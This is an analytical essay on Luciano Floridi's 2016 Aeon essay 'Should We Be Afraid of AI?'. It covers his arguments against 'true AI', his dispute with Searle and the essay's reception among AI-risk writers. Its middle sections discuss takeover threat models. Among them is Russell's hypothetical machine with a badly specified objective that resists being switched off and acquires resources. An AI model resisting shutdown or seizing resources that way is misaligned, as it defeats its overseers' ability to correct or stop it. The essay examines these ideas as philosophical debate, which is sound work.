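# Luciano Floridi's "Should We Be Afraid of AI?" (2016): Arguments, Reception and Forecasts

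## What does the essay say, and what was it answering?

*Should we be afraid of AI?* is an essay by the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, published by the online magazine Aeon on 9 May 2016. Floridi was then professor of philosophy and ethics of information at the University of Oxford, and The New Atlantis listed him the following winter as chair of the data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. He now teaches at Yale. In the essay, Floridi answers no. He uses "true AI" to mean a machine that really thinks and understands, and he says such a machine is logically possible but sees nothing in computer science to suggest we should expect one. He argues that we should attend instead to the harm people may do with the unthinking machines they already have.

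### The alarm of 2014 and 2015

Floridi traces the fear he wants to dispel to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most later writers say "superintelligence" instead of "ultraintelligence", and many call the turning point the "singularity".

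Floridi quotes Good at length and then supposes that Good's condition fails. The machines might then enslave humanity and pursue their own ends, like the Terminator of the films. He observes that famous people were taking this seriously half a century after Good, and he quotes three of them. Floridi (2022) supplies the press reports behind the quotations in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, an enlarged version of the essay. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared building it to "summoning the demon", and suggested national or international regulation. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in January 2015, during a question-and-answer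 session on Reddit.

These remarks were only a few sentences each, and none of the three men explained in them how the catastrophe would happen. They also expected different things. Gates thought that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which he welcomed if people managed it well, and that they would become a concern a few decades later. The remarks were easy to argue against, which limits how much the essay can prove by rebutting them.

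### The quarrel with Searle and the versions of the text

Floridi had already printed much of the Aeon essay elsewhere, and its two-sided structure owes much to an earlier dispute. In October 2014 the Berkeley philosopher John Searle reviewed two books in The New York Review of Books: Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*, on how information technology changes people's picture of themselves, and *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out how a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Searle wrote that Floridi "celebrates the revolution" while Bostrom is "apocalyptic", a contrast that Simeone (2022) uses as a starting point for her study of the pair in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*. Searle rejected both books. He argued that computers will not rise up and kill people "all by themselves" because they literally have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or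 agency (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

Floridi answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He wrote that he had never claimed computers think. He described the machines as ordinary artefacts, "no cleverer than a toaster", which outperform people at more and more tasks because people have filled the world with technology that suits the machines. He also denied holding that reality itself is made of information; he claimed only that people now conceive of it that way. Searle replied in the same issue that information exists either in conscious minds or, derivatively, in things such as books and computers that conscious minds interpret, so it cannot be basic to reality. He added that it is trivial to say only that our concepts of the world are informational, since giving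 information is what concepts do. He supported his reading of Floridi with a line from the book, "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", which Floridi does not explain in his letter. But in the longer passage that Searle quotes, Floridi equates the real and the informational only "once we interpret" reality informationally.

Searle's review attacked Floridi alongside Bostrom, and this matters more for the essay on AI than the metaphysics does. Floridi thought Searle was accusing him of believing in thinking machines. In the spring of 2015 he responded with a paper in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association (APA), *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* In it he invented two rival churches, one of believers in true AI and one of disbelievers. He put Searle in the second and placed himself between them.

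Floridi (2016) published a shorter version for general readers, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, as a column in the Financial Times on 25 January 2016. It leaves out the churches and Searle and concentrates on the believers. In the Aeon essay of May, Floridi brought the churches back and expanded the 2015 material with Good's passage, a then recent story about a chatbot, some remarks on the mathematical limits of computation, and five recommendations. In October 2016 he and Searle debated AI in person at a conference that the Review's foundation held with Fritt Ord, a Norwegian foundation, and Floridi later circulated the recording. The longest version appeared in an Italian journal in 2022. It keeps the argument and most of the jokes, brings in newer systems such as the language model GPT-3, and equates true AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

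Floridi equates true AI with AGI, but the two terms commonly mean different things. AGI usually means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a standard of performance, like Good's. Floridi's examples of true AI are film characters with minds: HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Data in *Star Trek* and Samantha in *Her*. He contrasts them with the digital assistant Siri and his own Roomba vacuum cleaner.

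### The dark room and the two churches

The essay opens with a person entering a dark room in an unknown building, who can either panic about monsters or switch on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. The room is the future of AI, the monsters are Good's machines, and the furniture stands for the practical problems that Floridi thinks the fear of monsters hides.

Floridi's example of furniture is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, about six weeks before the essay appeared. Microsoft expected Tay to grow smarter by talking with people. Users fed it abuse, it began to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust, and the company withdrew it after 16 hours and apologised. Floridi writes in the Aeon text that Tay worked "no better than kitchen paper", since it soaked up whatever people poured on it, and concludes, "This is the state of AI today." The story fits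 his thesis that the trouble starts with people, but a single failed chatbot is weak evidence about a whole field. Earlier in March, the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Floridi later acknowledges in the essay that machines now beat people at Go, and he treats this as another success that needs no intelligence.

He then turns to the believers, whom he calls the Church of Singularitarians, and ascribes three "dogmas" to them. They believe that some form of artificial ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that the present generation has a primary duty either to prevent it or to ensure it is benign. Floridi compares this belief to an end-times religion in which good fights evil and salvation is at stake. He calls it irrefutable because, in the Aeon wording,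 it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". He adds that believers tend to predict dates close enough to cause worry but too distant for anyone now alive to see the predictions fail.

Floridi changed the wording of the first dogma between versions. In 2015 and 2016 he wrote that Singularitarians think ultraintelligence is "likely", and in 2022 that they think it is "likely or at least not impossible". He insists in every full version that true AI is not logically impossible, so he shares the belief as the looser wording describes it and disagrees only about how probable such a machine is. He argues mainly that something can be free of contradiction without anyone having reason to expect it.

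The disbelievers get the name AItheists, and Floridi gives them a chain of reasoning:

1. AI is nothing more than computers.
2. Every computer is a Turing machine, the abstract model of computation that Turing devised, in which a device reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules.
3. A Turing machine is a purely "syntactic" engine: it handles symbols by their shape and has no access to what they mean.
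4. A syntactic engine cannot think, know or be conscious.

From this the AItheists infer that AI does not exist. In the 2015 and 2022 versions they also conclude that, since it does not exist, it can cause no problems, so people can relax and enjoy their gadgets. The third and fourth steps are recognisably Searle's. His best-known argument imagines a man who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for the characters. His answers look fluent, but he understands none of them. According to the blog post *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017), Floridi refers to Searle, among others, at this point in the Aeon text.

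Floridi calls both churches mistaken and says that "good philosophy is almost always in the boring middle", but his own position is much closer to the AItheists'. He accepts nearly all of their chain of reasoning, and in the 2015 paper he says he agrees with much of Searle's AItheism. In the Aeon essay he writes that "No conscious, intelligent entity is going to emerge from a Turing Machine". By 2022 he had softened this, saying that nobody seems able to explain how one might emerge. As late as June 2025, he told Public Seminar that talk of AI "understanding" is a new form of animism, like seeing faces in clouds.

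Floridi rejects the AItheists' last inference, from "computers do not think" to "there is nothing to discuss". It is doubtful that Searle ever drew that inference, since the sentence Hibbard quotes denies only that computers will attack people on their own initiative and doesn't rule out other problems. Floridi and Searle differ more sharply over the word "agency". Searle denies that computers have any, while Floridi holds that they have a great deal, in the sense that they complete tasks successfully, and that they have it without intelligence. In 2022 he called this divorce of agency from intelligence the first in human history.

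### Which opponents he names

The people Floridi puts in each church vary with the version.

| Version | Believers or alarmists he names | Disbelievers he names |
|---|---|---|
| APA Newsletter, spring 2015 | Gates, Hawking, Musk; Eric Schmidt of Google on the Turing test | Searle |
| Financial Times, January 2016 | Musk, Hawking, the inventor Ray Kurzweil; Schmidt again | None |
| Aeon, May 2016 | Good, Hawking, Gates and Musk, in the opening | Searle, among others |
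| Enlarged version, 2022 | Good, Hawking, Gates, Musk, Schmidt, Kurzweil; Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a footnote | Searle, Hubert Dreyfus, David Harel and others, by citation |

Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the idea of the singularity. The Financial Times column cites his prediction that AI will exceed human comprehension and control by 2045. The 2022 version cites a different forecast of his, true AI by 2029, and Floridi jokes that this is just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday.

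Floridi does not mention Bostrom in the opening of the Aeon essay, where he lists the people he is answering. Nor does he address Bostrom's arguments in the passages on the three dogmas, logical possibility or the limits of computation. The 2022 footnote cites Bostrom's and Russell's books as examples of works that popularised the fear and refers readers to a review for the books' limits, but it does not rebut their arguments.

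The omission matters because Bostrom's case does not depend on the picture that Floridi mocks. As Simeone recounts it, Bostrom's superintelligence could easily have goals unlike human ones, and almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources without limit. Humanity might then die out because it lost its habitat, even if the machine bore it no malice. Bostrom complained in his book about "those inane Terminator pictures". In the Aeon essay, Floridi was arguing against Good's paragraph and three celebrities' remarks, although commentators have often presented him and Bostrom as the opposing voices in this debate.

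### The fourth revolution and "Humanity At Large"

After dismissing both churches, Floridi turns to what he thinks the debate should be about. He borrows Sigmund Freud's list of scientific blows to human self-importance. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, and Freud himself from the centre of reason, by showing how much of the mind is unconscious. Floridi adds a fourth blow, which he credits to Turing. People are no longer at the centre of the "infosphere", Floridi's word for the world of information, because they now share it with devices that process information and act on it.

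This revolution does not require the devices to think. In the 2015 paper, he writes that people thought they were smart because they could play chess, and now a phone plays better than a master. The phone gets its result by a different method from the human player, just as a dishwasher cleans dishes differently from a person at the sink. Part of his explanation is "enveloping", the reshaping of surroundings to suit machines. The Financial Times column gives the example of car manufacturers, which build an environment around their industrial robots instead of releasing them into the world.

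In his 2014 reply, Searle objected to the sequence itself. He argued that the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, whereas information in a computer counts as information only because conscious people take it that way. He also found nothing in Turing's work resembling the view that Floridi attributed to Turing, and Floridi's letter includes no quotation from Turing to counter this. The first objection does less damage to the essay, which needs only the claim that machines now do things people had thought set them apart. Chess programs support that claim whatever information turns out to be.

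If the machines are capable and mindless, Floridi reasons, responsibility for what they do stays with people. The 2015 paper turns this into a pun on the murderous computer of *2001*: "The problem is not HAL but H.A.L., Humanity At Large." He repeats it as a heading in 2022. The Aeon essay ends with five recommendations, which Floridi addresses to an unspecified "we":

1. Make AI friendly to the environment, and use the smartest available technology against evils such as environmental disasters, financial crises, war, famine and poverty.
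2. Make AI friendly to people, so that it treats them always as ends and never as mere means, a principle he takes from Immanuel Kant.
3. Make AI's stupidity work for human intelligence. AI will disrupt, eliminate and create millions of jobs; everyone should share the benefits, and society should bear the costs.
4. Make AI's predictive power serve freedom and autonomy, so that marketing, nudging and the fight against crime never undermine human dignity.
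5. Make AI "make us more human", since the serious risk is that people misuse it to the detriment of most of humanity and the planet.

Floridi lists these five aims without attaching a law, institution or test to any of them. The first, despite its name, covers what AI might do for the planet but not the energy that AI itself consumes. Hawking, Gates and Musk would not have objected to any of the five. Musk's call for a regulator, which Floridi quotes near the start as an example of alarm about AI, is more specific than any of these aims.

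## Is "true AI" as implausible as Floridi argues?

Floridi's five aims can replace the fear of superintelligence only if that fear has no good basis. He gives six arguments that it has none, spread over the 2015, 2016 and 2022 versions. These arguments could support the conclusion that nobody has given a good reason to expect true AI, or the stronger conclusion, which Floridi states in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, that true AI is "utterly implausible". The first conclusion does not establish the second, just as having no reason to expect rain tomorrow is not a reason to expect sunshine.

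### Bare possibility

The first argument concerns the word "could":

1. Singularitarians defend their worry by saying that ultraintelligence could develop.
2. This "could" means only that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea.
3. Countless absurd ideas contain no contradiction, and nobody should act on them.
4. So the "could" gives no reason to worry.

In the Aeon wording, preserved in *Philosophy doesn't do nuance*, Floridi contrasts "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell, with "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being". The 2015 paper adds the possibility that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you ten million dollars. In 2022 Floridi uses the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that circles the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody should believe the teapot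 exists, even though its existence can't be disproved.

The argument is valid and works against anyone who relies on possibility alone, but it does not show that true AI is improbable. People reject the teapot because somebody would have had to launch it, and as far as anyone knows nobody has. Many people, however, are trying to build true AI. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, uses this point against the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that nobody is likely to try moving billions of people to Mars, but people already devote huge resources to making AI more capable.

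Expert opinion in 2016 did not favour Floridi. According to Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016), most AI specialists thought it more likely than not that machines would match human intelligence within the century. Floridi distrusts such forecasts. He recalls that Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the networking standard Ethernet, predicted the collapse of the internet in 1996 and had to liquefy his article and drink it. That is a fair reason to discount the specialists' forecasts, but doing so leaves the probability of true AI unknown, and Floridi's argument requires it to be tiny.

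Floridi comes closest to giving a positive reason for thinking true AI implausible in 2022, when he compares it to a calculation that is logically possible but will never happen because it would outlast the universe. Anyone can check how long such a calculation would take by estimating the number of steps and dividing by the computer's speed. Floridi offers no comparable estimate for true AI.

### The Four Horsemen

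Some believers claim, more carefully, that if superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi accepts this, and in 2022 he even insisted on "would" where Hawking had said "could". But he replies that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, humanity would be in deeper trouble. A conditional gives a reason to act only if its first half has some chance of coming true, and there is no chance that the Horsemen will appear.

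This is logically right, but Floridi concedes a lot by agreeing that superintelligence would be disastrous. Everything then depends on how likely superintelligence is. Suppose the disaster would kill eight billion people. At a probability of one in a hundred, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and at one in a trillion it is less than a hundredth of one life. The comparison with the Horsemen suggests the second probability only because readers already think the Horsemen have almost no chance of appearing. Floridi has to show separately that superintelligence is similarly unlikely, so this argument adds nothing to his others.

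Floridi makes a better point in 2022 against people who say "better safe than sorry". By that logic, he says, you should carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. Anyone who multiplies an invented probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any precaution. Stuart Russell's example doesn't depend on an invented probability. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. This is a good answer to people who think superintelligence is merely far off. It helps less than Russell suggests, though, because Floridi denies that there is any evidence superintelligence is coming.

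### Nobody knows how to build it

Floridi's case for "utterly implausible" rests mainly on ignorance:

1. Nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little of how their own brains and intelligence work.
2. People do not succeed in building what they have no idea how to build.
3. So true AI is utterly implausible.

This argument, unlike the first two, at least offers evidence against true AI, but its weak step is the second. People built working aeroplanes before they had a full theory of lift, and breeders improved crops and livestock for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Evolution produced the human brain, which shows that trial and selection can produce intelligence without a designer who knows how it works. Evolution took a very long time, though, so the example is little help in predicting when true AI might arrive.

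In 2022, Floridi described a colleague's argument that people once wrongly thought flying was impossible, so they might be wrong about true AI too. Floridi objected that this reasoning is far too permissive, since one could replace true AI with "being immortal". He is right about that version of the argument. But flight can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that builders need a theory first, and a single counterexample defeats a general rule. Immortality is a poor parallel in any case, because we know from birds that heavy things can fly and from brains that matter can think, but we have no example of an immortal person.

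Floridi could fall back on the words "no idea how we might begin", since the first aviators had kites and gliders to start from, even without a theory. The two sides disagreed about whether AI had a similar starting point in 2016, and one of Floridi's own examples weakens his case. In 2022 he wrote that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, given only the rules of the game. Its makers did not need to understand how a master thinks. The example shows how a learning method can stand in for a theory, though it proves nothing about intelligence in general, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

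Ignorance also makes forecasting harder in both directions. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. That story is popular because it is unusual, and many hard problems stay hard. Still, Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI are difficult to predict, and someone who understands little about intelligence is badly placed to say which methods cannot produce it. In 2022 Floridi scolded experts who answer "not yet" when asked about true AI, but the ignorance he describes supports that answer much better than it supports "never".

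### The tree and the Moon

Floridi also denies that the machines of the time were a step in the right direction. Futurist Gerd's *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi* reprints the Aeon passage in which Floridi asks how an ultraintelligent machine could ever evolve from the skill of parking in a tight spot. Floridi says that climbing a tree is "the end of the journey", not a small step towards the Moon. He later credits the point to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Mark Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* gives Dreyfus's name for the mistake, the "first step fallacy".

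As an argument, the image of climbing a tree to reach the Moon needs two premises. The first is that progress counts as a step towards a goal only if more of the same method could reach it. The second is that more of the methods that park a car, clean a floor or win at chess could never produce a mind. The conclusion follows, and the first premise is sensible, but the second is the point in dispute. People know that trees do not lead to the Moon because they know roughly how tall trees grow and how far away the Moon is, and no one has comparable figures for AI.

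A fairer test is whether a method carries over from one task to another. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and Floridi says in the Financial Times that his Roomba will never book itself a holiday with his credit card. The comparison fits such machines. It already fit AlphaZero less well, because its makers used one learning method for several games. Floridi needed the comparison to hold for every method in AI, and general-purpose models have since made that claim very hard to defend.

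In 2022 he added a related argument, that present technology has the intelligence of an abacus, "i.e., zero", and that adding zeros together still gives zero. But a single nerve cell presumably understands nothing either, and people made of such cells understand a great deal. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out human intelligence.

### Turkeys and the S-curve

Singularitarians sometimes appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answers with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 pounds by 2014, so at that rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is about right, since the growth is roughly one per cent a year. Floridi argues that exponential growth need not continue and that many growth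 curves are really S-shaped, slowing after a steep middle, so nobody can infer superintelligence from past growth.

That is correct, and it refutes forecasts that merely extend a line on a chart. But knowing that a curve will flatten is of little use without knowing where. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and roughly double each year at first, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 1,000,000. On the standard S-curve, the level after t years is K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)), where K is the ceiling.

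| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 |

In year 4 the two differ by about 1.5 per cent, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. If 10,000 represents the ability of the best humans, the first technology never reaches it, and the second passes it in its fourteenth year. The first four years give neither a Singularitarian grounds to predict the crossing nor Floridi grounds to predict that growth will stop short of it. We can dismiss the giant turkeys because of what we know about bones and hearts, whatever the shape of the curve. Nobody knows of a similar limit that would stop machines just below the human level. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* finds no principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent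 than any living person.

Floridi makes a stronger objection in the Financial Times, where he points out that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence, and more transistors do not by themselves make a program more intelligent. But Good's intelligence explosion never depended on transistor counts. In the version Bostrom describes, each round of self-improvement goes faster than the last. That process might also flatten out early. Whether it would depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and neither Floridi's turkey analogy nor Moore's law can settle that.

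### Acting without understanding

The sixth argument is Floridi's most original, and he still defends it:

1. Every computer is a Turing machine, and a Turing machine understands nothing.
2. Computers succeed at tasks through data, processing power and surroundings that people have adapted to them, without any intelligence.
3. So their growing success does not bring an intelligent machine any nearer.
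4. So, in the wording of 2022, "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded".

*Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2015) gives the fullest account of the second premise. Floridi separates two aims of AI researchers, reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour and producing intelligence itself. The first has gone astoundingly well, but he thinks they have not even begun on the second. Enveloping explains how the first can succeed without the second. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within a robot's reach. To make a dishwasher, engineers put a box around a simple mechanism and arranged everything inside to suit it. Floridi suggests that ironing still takes people so long because nobody has found the right box for it.

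Floridi thinks people are now adapting the whole world to machines, with sensors, tags, satellites and machine-readable records. On this view, driverless cars manage better because the roads and data around them suit them better. He warns that people will end up adapting to the machines as well. He compares this to a marriage in which one partner is hard-working, stupid and inflexible, and the other, who is clever and lazy, does all the adjusting. His example is a home built with round walls and high-legged furniture to suit a Roomba.

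The general form of this idea is agency without intelligence. In 2004, Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent is something that interacts with its environment, acts without constant direction from outside, and can adapt. None of these requires a mind. Speaking to Public Seminar in 2025, Floridi compared an AI system to someone assembling a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *School of Athens* from behind a transparent screen. The viewer sees sky, columns and philosophers and assumes the assembler sees them too, but from the other side all the pieces are white, and the assembler matches them only by shape. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and others simply assume artificial systems can act, and Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. Even if both objections are right, these systems can still do damage.

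In the Aeon essay, Floridi supports the first premise with undecidable problems, for which no algorithm can always give the right yes-or-no answer. The best known is Turing's halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such program exists. This gives the premise little support, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem in every case, and a machine could surpass people at everything they do without solving it.

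Even if we grant Floridi's first premise, his argument has a problem between the third line and the fourth, where he moves from the absence of understanding to the absence of danger. The people who warn about superintelligence mostly do not define it by understanding. Good did not, and Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, leaving open whether it would be conscious or grasp meanings. Russell (2019), writing in The New York Times, calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and says the problem is not a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate people. His definition is close to Floridi's own idea of agency, and PhilTechTalks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency* notes that both men define AI in terms of agency.

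In Russell's account of the danger, a machine does not need an inner life, so it does not matter whether the machine sees philosophers or white puzzle pieces. People give the machine an objective but specify it badly, and the machine pursues it too capably for them to stop it. It resists being switched off because it could not achieve its objective while off, not because it wants to live. Greater ability would not correct a bad goal, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The account does require the machine to be very capable across many fields, which Russell assumes here without proving.

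Bishop shows that one can hold Floridi's view of machines and still fear them. A professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, he denies that computers can be conscious, understand anything or have mathematical insight. He argues that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, every rock and cup of tea would be conscious too, because any physical object can be mapped onto the same sequence of states over a short period. He concludes that there will be no singularity and that a human working with an AI will always outdo that AI alone. But he agrees with Hawking that AI poses an "existential threat", which he calls Artificial Stupidity. He fears autonomous weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a frightened mother, and systems that escalate against one another faster than people can step in. His comic example of escalation is two pricing programs that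 bid a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, up to nearly $23.7 million on Amazon.

Some of Bishop's evidence is weak. The armed robots on the South Korean border that he describes as terrifying had human operators in a nearby command centre, according to the report he quotes. The threat he describes also comes from machines that are bad at their jobs, which is much closer to the human folly that Floridi worries about than to Bostrom's superintelligence. But Bishop does establish that a machine's lack of understanding doesn't rule out its causing a catastrophe.

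Floridi's own texts contain three possible answers. The first, from 2022, is that anyone who defines thinking as processing more data more effectively is "having a linguistic debate". This is a good reply to someone who wants to call the machines thinkers, but it fails against Russell, whose argument about objectives doesn't depend on the words "think" and "intelligent".

Another answer is that people remain responsible. In the 2025 interview Floridi places the danger in a few powerful companies that answer only to markets, face little competition and can manipulate the public. On this view, a machine with a badly chosen objective would be another case of human misuse. Russell could agree about who is to blame. His own example is social-media algorithms that learned to increase clicks by manipulating what people want, and companies chose to deploy them. But even if a company is to blame,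 its engineers still need to know how to specify a safe objective and how to stop a capable system once it is running.

Floridi's best answer is enveloping, the practice of adapting environments to suit machines. If machines succeed only where people have prepared the environment, then no machine will be capable everywhere, and a runaway agent would be helpless outside its envelope. In a passage that the Canadian writer Stephen Downes quotes, Floridi expects AI to advance by turning tasks into something like games inside enveloped environments. This claim about what machines can do could be true. But Floridi also says that the enveloping of the world is robust and cumulative, and by 2015 he was pointing to financial markets and electronic health care, where software may both make decisions and carry them out. As people envelop more of the world, a mindless agent can act on more of it.

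He has also never specified the limits of agency without understanding. In the interview he marvels at "how much one can do by syntax" where people once thought it necessary to grasp meaning. Unless he can name some task that will always need understanding, a machine might meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence without being what Floridi calls true AI.

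## How was the essay received, and is fear of superintelligence a distraction?

Floridi's texts of 2015 and 2016 drew only a handful of published replies, and few deal closely with his case against true AI. Journalists and bloggers wrote most of the replies, often in response to the newspaper column or the 2015 paper rather than the Aeon essay. But after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many other people made Floridi's complaint that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from real problems, and researchers have since tested it.

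### The published reactions

The most hostile reply appeared in The Next Web on 1 February 2016, a week after the Financial Times column. *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) counts Floridi among the "Mickey Mouse philosophers" who may themselves be the problem. Much of the article is an appeal to authority, which has no bearing on how likely superintelligent machines are. Musk and Hawking are eminent, Musk had just co-founded OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped set up a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. Tallinn told the writer that he worried because he cared about his children.

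Two of The Next Web article's criticisms of Floridi's column are fair. Floridi calls anxieties about superintelligent machines "scientifically unjustified" straight after an anecdote about one silly answer in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. The writer replied that Floridi had the year wrong and that the program had scored 107 points out of 120 for relevance, correctness and clarity. One anecdote is weak support for such a broad claim, although Floridi had other arguments. The writer also complains that Floridi tells readers to focus on AI's actual challenges without naming them. That is nearly true of the column, and the five recommendations in the Aeon essay only partly make up for it. But the writer fears a "self-conscious machine", the same idea Floridi was attacking. Neither considered Russell's worry about a capable machine with a badly chosen goal.

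The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence independently made the same comparison with religion as Floridi. His blog post *Future of AI 5*, dated the same day as the Aeon essay, describes "Singularism" as "science expressing itself as religion", with the singularity as its day of judgment. A tweet then led him to Floridi's 2015 paper, and he added a note that Floridi had clearly been thinking about the idea for longer.

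Lawrence had a better example of a neglected problem than Floridi's, the chatbot Tay. DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google, had made an agreement with the Royal Free hospital covering the data of 1.6 million patients, without anyone consulting them. Lawrence believed that the company meant well, but he thought data and privacy got too little attention in public debate. He may have been right, but he offered no evidence that talk of the singularity caused the lapse, and New Scientist revealed the scale of the deal while such talk was widespread.

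Bill Benzon responded directly to the Aeon essay in a November 2017 blog post, *Philosophy doesn't do nuance*, and was mostly sympathetic. He thinks Floridi "hits pay dirt" in calling Singularitarianism irrefutable, and he shares Floridi's impatience with people who forget that exponential growth can level off. He then quotes a 1990 paper in which he and David Hays called a chess match between a computer and a human master as silly as a race between a train and a stagecoach. They expected people to eventually build a technology that could do what only humans had been able to do. Benzon presents this as consistent with Floridi's view, since Floridi also thinks machines will keep outperforming people. But a machine that could do everything people can do would be close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and Benzon does not mention this tension with Floridi's view.

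Some of the press presented Floridi as the spokesman for one side. Simeone quotes a 2017 article in WIRED Italy that describes experts as divided, with Bostrom warning of existential risks and Floridi doubting that the scenario is plausible. Apart from Searle's review, it is her only example from the press. The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse* includes Floridi's warning about misuse alongside the view that the worst case is "not the Matrix" but a future in which AI enriches only a minority.

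### The silence of AI safety researchers

Researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI seem to have largely ignored the essay. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, catalogued objections to their concerns in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He sorts them into six categories and quotes dozens of insults that sceptics have used, including "crypto-religious". His 140 references include Searle's review of Floridi and Bostrom but nothing by Floridi.

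A longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), *AI Risk Skepticism*, comes slightly closer, since its bibliography lists a 2017 article by Floridi, "Charting Our AI Future". They also reject the comparison between current AI and climbing a tree to reach the Moon, but they take the comparison from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, do not cite Floridi either. The researchers aim to give sceptical arguments from the media the rigorous treatment that they say academics have rarely given them, though Floridi's 2015 paper had by then been available for ten years. He may have been easy to overlook because he argued with Musk and Hawking and did not address Bostrom's reasoning. Their discussion of distraction answers an argument he shared with many others and is not a reply to him.

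### An empirical claim and a moral one

Floridi regards superintelligence as a worry of the rich world. Most of the evils that Floridi (2016) wants technology to tackle, such as famine and terrorism, have little to do with AI. In a 2020 article that Simeone quotes, he accuses people who call AI humanity's greatest risk of talking as if war, famine and global warming were "science fiction, or just negligible nuisances". His argument runs roughly as follows:

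1. People have limited attention and money for large problems.
2. Talk of superintelligence uses up some of what would otherwise go to poverty, climate change and the misuse of existing technology.
3. Those problems are real, while superintelligence is utterly implausible.
4. So it is irresponsible to spread the worry.

The second line is an empirical claim that surveys and budgets could confirm or refute. The conclusion is a moral claim that depends on both the second and third lines. Every campaign takes attention from something else, and nobody blames climate scientists for distracting people from malaria, because climate change is real. If superintelligence had even a 1% chance of killing everyone, drawing attention to it would be a duty. The charge of irresponsibility therefore depends on Floridi's case that superintelligence is "utterly implausible", and that case is weak. His complaint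 about tone is better, since even someone who fears superintelligence shouldn't speak of present suffering as trivial.

Simeone suggests how the diversion might work by borrowing the idea of "slow violence" from the environmental writer Rob Nixon, who uses it for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, such as pollution in poor countries. A sudden takeover by machines makes a more gripping story than biased suggestions from a search engine. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar suspicions. One said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make a runaway AI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The interviews show that these experts suspect a diversion, but don't test whether they are right.

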